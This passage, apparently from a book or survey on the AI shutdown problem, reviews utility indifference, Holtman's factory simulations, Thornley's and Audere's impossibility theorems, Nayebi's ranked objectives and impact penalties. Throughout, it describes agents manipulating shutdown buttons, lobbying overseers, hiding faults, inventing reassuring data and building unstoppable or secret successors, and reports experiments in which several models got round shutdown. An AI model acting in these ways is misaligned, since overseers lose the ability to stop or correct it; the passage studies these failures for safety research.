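The formula counts only the cases in which nobody presses the button, and the agent can influence which cases those are. Soares and colleagues showed this with a coin toss. The agent gets a normal utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. It can watch the toss, or first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

| First action | Heads | Tails | Expected U |
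|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | No press: 10 | No press: 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | No press: 10 | Press: 10 on average | 10 |

If the agent watches, nobody presses the button whichever way the coin lands, and the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press; arm] is 10. The correction then raises the tails case to 10 as well, so tails no longer lowers the average, even though the coin is still fair. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. If someone else had installed an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent would remove it, which breaks the second requirement.

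An agent that shuts itself down after losing a coin toss does little harm, but the same reasoning favours a bet at any odds. The agent could stake everything on a one-in-a-million prize, arrange for the shutdown button to be pressed whenever it lost, and value the plan as if it had already won. If it could not reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive whenever it was disappointed, so that people would press the button. If it knew that people would shut it down after hearing news it considered excellent, it would have a reason to change those people.

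Soares and colleagues compared the problem to one in evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good the news would be if you learned that you had taken it, even if the action does nothing to bring about the good outcome. The philosopher David Lewis had accused that theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

### The successor flaw

In their other example, an agent is starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. With slightly more work, it can make the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button. The figures below are invented, but the formula is theirs.

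| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 100 | 100.01 |
| Shutdown utility if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction f(a) | 100 | 1,000,100.01 |
| Total if somebody presses | 100 | 100.01 |

The agent builds machines that ignore the button. It gains 0.01 whether or not anyone presses the button, because f(a) offsets the million it would otherwise lose if someone did. Soares and colleagues proved that the result is the same however small the gain and however large the loss, so the agent gives up any amount of shutdown safety for any improvement in normal utility.

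The cause is a conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements. The fourth requires the agent to keep its machines stoppable, but the fifth, read strictly, requires it to behave exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button, so it cannot devote any resources to keeping them stoppable. Making the agent put protecting shutdown above everything else would not work either, since it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They left open how much it should devote to protecting shutdown.

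Both flaws come from aiming at the wrong target. The theorem is correct, and an agent with this utility function won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. But the arm doesn't lower the agent's utility, and the theorem doesn't cover whether the button still controls what the agent builds.

Armstrong helped write the critique of his own idea, so no one disputed that the flaws were real. The paper adds in one sentence that his version of indifference, which he described separately for the same workshop, avoids the successor flaw. However, that version makes agents act as if they held false beliefs, so they accept bad gambles, for example.

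### Counterfactuals and the timing of the correction

Soares and colleagues thought that the news problem might be fixable if the agent reasoned counterfactually instead of conditionally. The agent would then consider what would happen if nobody pressed the button and everything else stayed the same, rather than what happens in the cases where nobody presses it. With the arm built and the press blocked, the coin would still land tails half the time, so the arm would be worth 5, the same as watching, and even a tiny penalty for building it would make watching the better choice. They left the details to later work. The successor flaw looked harder to them, because compensating the agent for its losses is central to how indifference works.

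Two years later, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, set out several repairs using the example of a robot at a concert hall. The robot hands out wristbands to people old enough to drink and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the customers are old enough, the robot guesses a customer's age group correctly two times in three, and staff check 1% of its decisions. The robot scores about 0.50 per customer if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, but 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, because it can then sell more drinks.

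One repair rewards each sale according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity card. The robot cannot influence the answer, so it stops handing out wristbands to children. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this method fails when people need real control over an agent, because the reward depends on what would have happened under another policy rather than on what people actually do.

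To switch an agent from one objective to another, they calculate the correction at the moment of the switch. The agent receives what it could still have expected from the old objective at that point, minus what it now expects from the new one. This timing removes the incentive to build the arm. By the time the arm presses the button, the coin has already landed tails and the old objective is worth 0, so building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. However, they say the corrected reward "isn't stable", because an agent that deleted the correction from its own code would neither gain nor lose. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount, which would give the agent a small reason to keep the correction.

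In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth and David Lorell applied counterfactual reasoning more directly. Their AI contains two utility maximisers, one for normal work and one for shutdown, and takes a default action unless both agree on something else. The first plans as if outside intervention had fixed the button in the unpressed position, and the second as if it had fixed the button in the pressed position. When a reader asked in the comments about managing the news, the reply was that each maximiser acts as though no mechanism could cause a press, so neither gains by building one. Another commenter said the idea seemed closely related to an earlier version of indifference by Jessica Taylor.

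### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), Koen Holtman claimed to have built an agent that meets all five requirements. He developed a simulator, a mathematical model and the proofs together so that results from one could guide the others. In his test world, an agent runs a factory that can build ten cars at each of 25 steps. A petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1, until people press a button that makes every new petrol car worth −2. They will press it after the sixth step unless the agent lobbies them, which reduces its output by one car per step. An uncorrected agent lobbies, and if each step of lobbying delays the press by two steps, the people never press the button. Holtman added a correction calculated from the state of the world when the button is pressed, and the agent then stopped lobbying at every level of influence he showed.

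Holtman also simulated the coin and the arm, offering the agent a gamble that produces 20 cars if it wins and none if it loses, with an arm that presses the button after a loss. An agent using a version of the 2015 formula gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's own agent ignored the arm and gambled only when its chance of winning was at least 50%. But the arm required no resources in this simulation and came with the gamble, so whenever his agent gambled, it also built a device to press its own button. Holtman acknowledged that this fails the third requirement.

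He proposed designing such devices so that tampering with them lowers the agent's normal utility. His agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it lowered car production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when doing so raised production by 1%. The agent therefore meets the second and third requirements only if engineers build in this penalty and the normal utility function gives the agent no other reason to touch the button.

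The simulations also had a problem that Armstrong had foreseen in 2010. He had preferred a quantum measurement as the trigger partly because an AI that was certain of the outcome would have to divide zero by zero to calculate the correction. Holtman's simulated agent was often certain that people would press the button at the next step, so the average over cases in which nobody pressed it was undefined. When that average was set to zero, the agent started lobbying again.

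Holtman thought the successor flaw came partly from how the 2015 paper modelled the agent. The agent's utility function sat outside the modelled world, where nothing could damage it, so the agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman put the reward function inside the world and proved that, under stated conditions, the agent would avoid changes to the part that governs its behaviour after the button is pressed. This proof covers an agent that rewrites itself, but the agent still would not give up one car to save equipment it would need only after the press.

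Holtman therefore added a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain whatever it needs for a minimally successful shutdown, and a penalty of 10,000 whenever the score it could achieve after a button press fell below a set minimum. With the penalty, the agent gave up the car. Given the choice, it also built a second production line that it could stop rather than one that it couldn't. But a subagent that makes only petrol engines does not trigger the penalty, because the shutdown function counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman assumes that an advanced agent will prefer subagents it can stop and redirect, since its own plans may change. His claim to meet the fourth requirement depends on this assumption, which he did not prove.

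### Flaws that Holtman found in his own agent

Holtman could not finish one of his proofs without assuming that the world responds to the agent the same way whichever reward function is in its computer. This led him to ask whether an agent could gain by making that assumption false.

When the button is pressed, the correction subtracts the utility that an agent with only the shutdown function would get in the same world. The real agent can therefore gain by building a device that inspects its computer and blocks electric-car production if it finds only the shutdown function there. The device never goes off, because the real agent's computer always contains the combined function. But it would block the imagined agent, which lowers the amount subtracted and raises the real agent's utility. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press to receive that utility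 sooner. Holtman called this virtual self-sabotage and redesigned the correction so that the imagined agent's computer has the same contents as the real one's.

Other weaknesses are harder to remove. When an outsider offered Holtman's agent extra petrol cars in return for deleting the correction, it refused four cars but accepted six. With a further penalty, it held out until the offer reached about 5,000 cars. Holtman concluded that no agent can be corrigible in every possible world.

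In a companion paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman replaced the button with a terminal through which people can send the agent a new reward function. If the agent kept making petrol cars after an update, people would assume a fault and, after three steps, disable the petrol equipment. The agent always obeys the update, so this never happens. But the correction is calculated from an imagined future in which the agent disobeys, and that future is worth less because people disable the equipment. The agent therefore lobbied to postpone the update when it had a moderate amount of influence. With more influence, it did not, because the imagined agent could hold this off by lobbying. Holtman notes that an agent can provably satisfy all six requirements and still lobby in this way.

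His agent also plans as if no update will ever come. In one run, just before the update, it stopped production to expand a petrol line that it then never used. Holtman compared this to a government agency that keeps paying solar subsidies under the old rules until the day the policy changes, even if its staff know the policy has failed. He called this "bureaucratic blindness" and regarded it as part of what keeps people in control. However, it wastes money, and he had to add penalties to make the agent carry out some kinds of maintenance.

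### MIRI's workshops and Slepnev's comment

In 2025, MIRI still described the problem as unsolved. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints its account, an exchange in which a computer scientist suggests switching the utility functions in code, then joining them, then scaling them so that both offer the same expected utility. The last suggestion is just "some other clever idea", and MIRI replies that it amounts to an agent believing that nobody can ever press the button. Such an agent would frighten its user after every setback to cause a press, which is the coin-and-arm problem again.

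The account then describes MIRI's unsuccessful workshops with mathematicians, with the caveat that people have put far less work into the question than into string theory. MIRI also regrets calling it the shutdown problem. MIRI wanted an agent that lets people add one more piece of information to its preferences, and now thinks "preference-learning problem" would have been a better name. The workshops are weak evidence that no solution exists, because the account does not list the ideas people tried or the counterexamples that defeated them.

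Vladimir Slepnev responded to the passage about the workshops in a comment on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. He had come up with an idea after a few seconds' thought, found no flaw in it after a few more minutes, and written a post about it. A reader suggested comparing it with Armstrong's papers. Slepnev found that his idea was very similar to utility indifference with a known fix for the "managing the news" problem, and he withdrew the post because the idea was not new.

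In his example, Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a device calculates how long each journey would take from where he is then. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral 30, the device adds £10 to his pay. Bob gains nothing by pressing the button or by keeping Alice from pressing it.

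This arrangement also passes the coin test. Suppose Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge with three hours left, and there is an even chance that the bridge will be closed, adding an hour to his walk. He expects £160 if it is open and £100 if it is closed, or £130 on average. Under the 2015 formula, he would gain from a gadget that presses the button whenever the bridge is closed, because his plan would then be valued at £160. Slepnev's device calculates his pay after the closure, when he already expects only £100, so the gadget leaves his average at £130.

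Slepnev wrote that this fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two utility functions at any moment without giving the AI an incentive to control the button. He wondered why MIRI's book describes that problem as open, or at least implies that it is.

### What is solved

Slepnev is right about the narrow problem in a simple world like his, but MIRI also wanted an agent that would keep the switching code when it could edit itself and put the same button on any machine it built. Slepnev himself pointed out that Bob would not spend even one second on a route that keeps both destinations close. Suppose Bob can board a non-stop train that reaches the bridge a minute sooner but would add two hours to the trip if Alice changed her mind. He boards it, because the device would pay him £120 for the delay. Alice can still press the button, but it is much less useful to her, and Bob had no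 reason to prevent that, which is the same successor flaw as in the construction machines example.

| Problem | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Agent pays to cause or prevent a press | Solved in the three-step model, but Holtman's agent still lobbied in a world where people react to disobedience |
| Agent manages the news | Solved if the correction uses the situation at the press and tampering costs something |
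| Agent drops the correction when it rewrites itself | Holtman proved an incentive to keep it under stated conditions, though a large enough bribe overcomes it |
| Agent builds machines that ignore the button | Open in general; Holtman's penalty prevents some cases |
| Programmers must define a safe shutdown | Open |

The last problem, defining a safe shutdown, would remain even if the others were solved. Soares and colleagues describe an agent told to shut down halfway through constructing a building. If it drops control of its machinery at once, it may injure people nearby, and if it first takes down what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. Holtman's solution is a button that makes the agent accept a new reward function, so that people can describe the right way to stop when they know the situation. This is probably easier than writing one definition in advance,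 but people still have to write instructions without dangerous loopholes.

The table also assumes that developers can give an agent a utility function of their choice. MIRI grants in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* that training might not be able to produce the right design even if developers knew what it was, but thinks they would at least know what to aim for.

### Whether a maximiser is the right model

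All of these formulas are for expected utility maximisers. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argued that MIRI's failure to make such agents corrigible does not justify much confidence that the problem is hard, because the 2015 paper considers only these agents and the arguments for that restriction are weak. Someone replied that building a useful agent on a different foundation is probably harder than finding a clever trick for maximisers. The first commenter answered that the papers and the record so far suggest no such trick exists. Another critic said that research advanced enough to support MIRI's confidence would look like twenty papers, each weakening the assumptions in several ways and recording how agents could escape the impossibility results. Thornley had by then proved three more general theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024). Soares and colleagues had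 themselves written that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximisation, though they could not say what would replace it.

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes argued that the problem lay in what the agent has preferences about. He thought earlier researchers had looked for a utility function over future states of the world, and that no such function could express "the humans will remain in control". A machine could take control now and give it back later, and the final state would look the same as if humans had kept control throughout. He proposed an AI that scores each plan both on how well it achieves its task and on how well it fits the idea of people staying in control.

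A commenter pointed out that the 2015 utility function takes in the first action, the observation and the second action, which together make up the whole history of that small world. Byrnes admitted that he had not read the paper on indifference and corrected the post. He still believed that MIRI's researchers expected powerful AIs to care only about long-term outcomes.

Another critic of *Consequentialism & corrigibility* thought the proposal was too abstract to assess, and asked Byrnes to describe a toy world and write "the humans remain in control" as a formula for it. The critic argued that without such a formula, anyone looking for a flaw in the design must first fill in its details, and the proposer can then reply that he meant a different version. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint in 2006, when Hibbard did not specify a learning algorithm.

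## Proofs that rule out whole classes of shutdown designs

A counterexample shows that one formula fails, but the proposer can try another. Holtman, for example, kept repairing his agent as his simulations turned up new loopholes. Some critics have therefore studied the requirements for a design instead of individual formulas. They take a few properties that any acceptable design seems to need and prove that no agent can have them all.

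### Four letters and a circle

In *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, forum user Audere considered an agent that pursues some utility function U but should not care whether a certain event, such as a button press, happens. Audere set two conditions. Under "sane pure bets", if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U. Under "weak indifference", the agent prefers an action that gives more expected U than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't, regardless of how the two actions affect the event's probability. An agent that broke the second condition would be giving up utility to make the event more or less likely.

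Audere then imagined a war between Northland and Southland. The agent should not care who wins, but it may bet on the result by sending a courier to either country. The courier charges an extra 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He also argues so well for peace that the country he visits will probably surrender, leaving it a 10% chance of winning.

| Action | Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
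|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| NS | Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| SS | Southland | Southland | 0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| SN | Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

The two conditions settle four comparisons:

1. The agent prefers NS to NN. The courier goes to Northland either way, so the odds are the same, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
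2. It prefers SS to NS, because SS pays 0.1 more whoever wins.
3. It prefers SN to SS, because the odds are again the same and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
4. It prefers NN to SN, because NN pays 0.1 more whoever wins.

The agent therefore prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent has no best option. Audere showed how to construct the same kind of cycle for any utility function that gives at least two outcomes different values.

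One commenter translated the story into a shutdown problem. Southland's victory stands for shutdown, and sending a courier to Northland stands for behaviour that alarms the evaluators. Betting on Northland stands for building factories that would be expensive to wind down, and betting on Southland stands for cautious work that can stop at any time.

The proof also helped Audere find a flaw in the 2015 indifference formula. That formula makes the agent indifferent to a press, so it must break the sane pure bets condition somewhere. Suppose the delivery robot has a 30% chance of shutdown and can take a bet that does not affect this chance. It gains 1 parcel if nobody presses the button and loses 1,000 if somebody does. On average the bet loses 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 1 = 299.3 parcels. But the formula counts only the cases in which nobody presses. The robot therefore values accepting the bet at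 91 parcels and declining it at 90, so it accepts. Unlike the failures with the coin and the arm, this one involves no tampering with the button.

Commenters questioned the conditions rather than the logic. One imagined an AI that is supposed to make people more intelligent. It can run careful trials, or release a virus that works sooner and also makes everyone love the AI. Nobody is likely to press the shutdown button in either case, so sane pure bets requires the AI to release the virus. Another commenter said that a corrigible agent should want to shut down when its users want it to, rather than be indifferent to shutdown. Someone replied that such an agent would have a reason to influence what its users want. Audere advised looking for designs that break one or both conditions in clear, limited ways.

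### Thornley's three theorems

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, submitted proofs to the AI Alignment Awards, a prize contest, and turned part of the entry into a journal article. Thornley covered a wider class of agents than Soares and colleagues had, including some that no utility function describes.

His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The choice changes only the probability of a press. If the agent prefers what happens without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one, and if it prefers what happens after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. This holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

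- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and takes its own later choices into account.
- It does not mind tampering with the button as such, and cares only about what follows.
- It does not care how probability is divided between outcomes it values equally.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity).
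- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A.

The first theorem does not cover an agent with no preference about the button, but the second shows that such agents are rare. It also assumes completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can find from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and it always prefers more facts in a run of a given length. If it values a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2 exactly equally, it must prefer a long run with 3 to that short run. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run, it can lack a preference in at most 6. In the other 30, it has a reason to tamper with the button.

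Tampering normally takes time and energy, which might deter the agent. The third theorem addresses this by considering the agent's patience. A useful agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it is also indifferent between shutting down after the first step and finding nothing at the second, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and find 101 later. More patient agents will give up more facts to prevent a shutdown.

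Together, the theorems nearly rule out an agent that ranks every outcome consistently, plans ahead, distinguishes good results from better ones, waits for later rewards and still reliably leaves its shutdown button alone. This puts a critic in a stronger position than Yudkowsky was in against Hibbard, who named no algorithm. A critic with a theorem doesn't need to know the algorithm, because the proposer has to say which condition the design breaks.

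For each condition, Thornley asked whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether doing so would help. He found none for which both answers were clearly yes. An agent that cannot think one step ahead is useless. Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering, but like the penalties Soares and colleagues rejected, this dislike might not cover tricks nobody had thought of. It might also be too weak to stop the agent from taking a large enough opportunity.

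### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. Someone may have no preference between two flavours of ice cream, and still have none after one of them gets a better topping. If they had valued the flavours exactly equally, they would now prefer the one with the better topping. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a preferential gap. He wants an agent to have such a gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown.

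A second rule, Timestep Dominance, covers choices the agent makes without knowing when shutdown will come. The agent compares two options separately for each possible shutdown time, and prefers one if it is at least as good for every time and better for some. Suppose the delivery robot could face shutdown at noon or in the evening, and hiding its fault would use time in which it could deliver 5 parcels.

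| | Leave the fault visible | Hide the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels if shutdown comes at noon | 40 | 35 |
| Parcels if shutdown comes in the evening | 90 | 85 |
| Chance that it comes at noon | 30% | 10% |
| Average number of parcels | 75 | 80 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the averages, so it hides the fault. Thornley's agent ignores the chance of an early shutdown when it chooses. It compares 40 with 35 and 90 with 85, so it leaves the fault visible.

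Thornley would create the gaps by putting an agent through the same situation many times and reducing its reward whenever it repeated a length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a test of this method by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues. Their agents moved around small grids, collected coins and could press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to choose the available lengths almost equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

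John Wentworth objected in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that an agent could exploit gaps in its own preferences. Suppose the button is pressed on half of all days. It goes unpressed on the other half, with work going badly on 40% of all days and well on 10%. The agent could cause presses on most of the bad days and prevent an equal number on days when work would go well. The button would still be pressed on half of all days, but work would now go well on 40% and badly on 10%. The agent prefers this because it has just as many unpressed days and they go better, but people have lost control over when the button works. Wentworth and others call this trammelling.

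Thornley replied that trammelling can give the agent a preference where it had none but cannot reverse one it already has. He argued that tampering takes effort, so an agent that follows Timestep Dominance already prefers to leave the button alone. A commenter answered that tampering sometimes takes no effort or even saves it. Inventing data to reassure the operators may take less effort than collecting it, and letting a faulty button fail takes less effort than repairing it. Thornley accepts that his agent would choose at random if tampering took no effort, and hopes that developers can always make it take a little. He also admits that his agent could block the button by accident, for example by building a lemonade stand on it.

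Wentworth and David Lorell had also argued that agents with incomplete preferences end up with strategies that are worse by the agents' own standards, which would give them a reason to complete their preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen responded with a set of theorems to show that this is false.

A review in the comments on Thornley's proposal gives a counterexample to Timestep Dominance itself, a rule meant to stop an agent from using resources to make shutdown less likely. An agent that wants paperclips can build a successor openly or in secret, and secrecy makes shutdown less likely. The rule compares these options on the assumption that nobody shuts the agent down before it finishes. People who know about the successor can still fight it, so secrecy yields more paperclips and the rule does not exclude it. Thornley called this a nice point, but suggested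 that people who had watched the agent build openly and had not stopped it would probably cooperate with the successor too. The reviewer thought this unclear, and said that one such case was enough to show that the guarantee fails.

Another commenter found a problem in the training method. An agent could pick a length at random at the start of each game and then plan for exactly that length. Its choices would look neutral, but it would have a reason to kill anyone who might disrupt the plan. Thornley agreed this was a good point.

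Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent less useful. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. With 1 coin in the short game and 1,000 in the long one, it collects about 500 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 1,000. Both get the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which compares an agent only with the best result for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Some loss is unavoidable, since an agent that will do a lot to keep running is the kind that resists shutdown. But people often want a machine to keep running, and the neutral agent doesn't take that into account.

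### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Other proposers drop the assumption that enough of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) does this with ranked utilities and also makes the agent's preference about shutdown depend on what the person has asked for.

Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University developed the ranking idea furthest, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026. Nayebi starts by proving that no single reward function makes an agent meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every world of a certain kind. In these worlds, shutdown earns nothing, some disasters earn a little, and one action permanently replaces the agent's reward with more than twice the most it could otherwise get.

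The proposed agent has five separate scores, which Nayebi calls utility heads. The top one gives +1 when the agent asks for approval before acting, and −1 when it acts without asking or switches itself off. The others, in order, reward it for keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding drastic or irreversible changes, and doing its task. Large gaps between the weights keep the task from outweighing safety. Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1 and has a weight of 1, while the approval score has a weight of 34. Acting without asking then lowers the weighted total by 68, while a better task score can raise it by at most 2.

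Nayebi proves that, in a single round, this agent always asks first, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. A further theorem extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create subagents. It also puts an upper bound on the chance of failure when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites the framework as one that provably satisfies the corrigibility criteria, but does not examine the framework's assumptions.

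Much of the result depends on those assumptions. Once the agent has asked for approval, the rules of the game carry out the person's answer, so the agent cannot ignore an order to shut down. Its subagents are corrigible because Nayebi defines the action that creates them as copying all five heads. The agent also asks for approval of everything it does, which is practical only if someone can judge each step. The design escapes the paper's own impossibility proof because every score in its game has a fixed limit, not because the scores are weighted. The five weighted scores still add up to one number, so an action that permanently replaced this number with a large enough constant would tempt this agent too, but the limits ensure that no such action exists.

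The theorem for many rounds also needs a very impatient agent. A discount factor γ sets how much the agent values reward one step later, compared with the same reward now. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to be larger than

2γ/(1 − γ) × (the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible score).

One of the margins is smaller than the fourth head's weight. The first three weights are all larger than the fourth, so the sum of the weights is more than four times the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent would prefer 12 facts now to 101 facts at the next step, so it would fail the modest usefulness test in Thornley's example. A more patient agent, with a higher γ, might still behave well, but the theorem does not cover it.

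Nayebi says that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models and that researchers still have to find ways for a model to learn the five scores.

### Whether the conditions describe real systems

These proofs are informative only to the extent that their conditions are realistic. Thorstad does not dispute Thornley's proofs, but notes that nobody in them asks the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when told to. An urgent request also gives an agent evidence that continuing is dangerous, as in the off-switch game. And an agent that respects people's wishes would mind tampering with the button after a request, which violates one of the six conditions.

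This is a good objection to predicting from the theorems alone that an AI would ignore a desperate order to stop, but it is less helpful to a designer. Before people ask the agent to shut down, it may be able to influence whether they ask, and the first theorem then applies to the request as it does to the button. Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem requires that agents not try to prevent such requests. Respect for people's wishes ensures this only if that respect is general and strong enough, and Thornley doubts that training can guarantee that it will be.

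Experiments offer some support to both sides. Thorstad cites Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a later test by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply.

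Thorstad finds a less realistic condition in a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár that trained agents will probably avoid shutdown in certain new situations. The theorem assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training examples. If so, learning not to steal garden snakes would make a model no less likely to steal an albino one, but real models usually apply such lessons to similar cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), also by Thorstad, makes a related criticism of earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Those theorems show what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values, which is little evidence of what it will do with the values it has.

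## Penalties for side effects, and the subagent objection

While the shutdown designs are meant to keep an agent stoppable, other proposers have tried to limit the damage it can do before anyone stops it. They subtract an impact penalty from the agent's reward, in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or its own power. Stuart Armstrong, who had designed some of the first impact penalties, later found a way around several of them by letting the agent build a second agent, an action the designers had left out of their test worlds.

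### Three measures of impact

An AI told to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) wanted to prevent such results without listing everything the AI must not do. They gave the AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u scores how well it does the task, R measures its impact and μ is the weight given to impact. They also capped u so that no success at the task could make up for an enormous impact.

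Defining R is difficult because every action moves some atoms. The designers proposed a method they called twenty billion questions. They choose a huge number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates the probability of each combination of values if someone switches the AI on, and the probability if a random fault keeps it off. R is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any combination. The designers hope that an AI could not take over the world without affecting some of these facts.

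*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) instead bases the penalty on which states the agent could still bring about. A state's reachability is 1 if the world is already in it, and falls towards 0 as the agent needs more steps to get there. The penalty, called relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability over all states. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could get back to one particular state, so an agent that had broken one vase received no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Relative reachability penalizes every breakage, because each one puts more states out of reach.

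The third measure, attainable utility preservation, comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. It asks how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued only that goal. The agent maximises

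R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the reward for the task, λ is the weight of the penalty, and SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose the delivery robot can drive through a storeroom full of vases for a reward of 1, or go round it for 0.95. The robot has three auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | Attainable if it does nothing | Attainable if it drives through | Change |
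|---|---|---|---|
| Polish vases | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Collect broken pottery | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Keep the battery charged | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The changes add up to 8 and the scale is 40. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, driving through is worth 1 − 0.67 × 8/40 = 0.866. If going round leaves all three goals unaffected, it is worth 0.95, so the robot goes round without anyone having to tell it that vases matter. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random and found that as few as five were enough, presumably because many goals depend on the same things.

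The formula counts gains as well as losses, even though people would not mind if the robot became better at what they want. Turner and colleagues included gains so that the penalty would discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that hides from the people coming to switch it off can achieve more than one that lets them, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

### Baselines

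To measure change, the designer has to choose a baseline to compare the world with. The proposers themselves found a counterexample to each of the obvious choices.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks after all |
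| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | While driving on a winding road it spills coffee without penalty, because doing nothing would have meant a crash |

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to deal with the vase example. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it in their revised paper, which also describes the car example.

The stepwise baseline also handles delayed effects poorly. Suppose people will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is running. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting one step first is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. If the agent instead compares disabling the switch and then waiting with only waiting, the penalty is large, because only waiting ends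 in shutdown.

With this correction, attainable utility preservation passed all five of the tests that Turner and colleagues set, including one with an off switch. Relative reachability, as first published, failed two of them. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass both if it used the same baseline and penalized gains, so the results are better evidence about those two choices than about which measure is better. The agents in these tests could only move in four directions, push things and wait, so they could not build anything.

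### A helper outside the penalty

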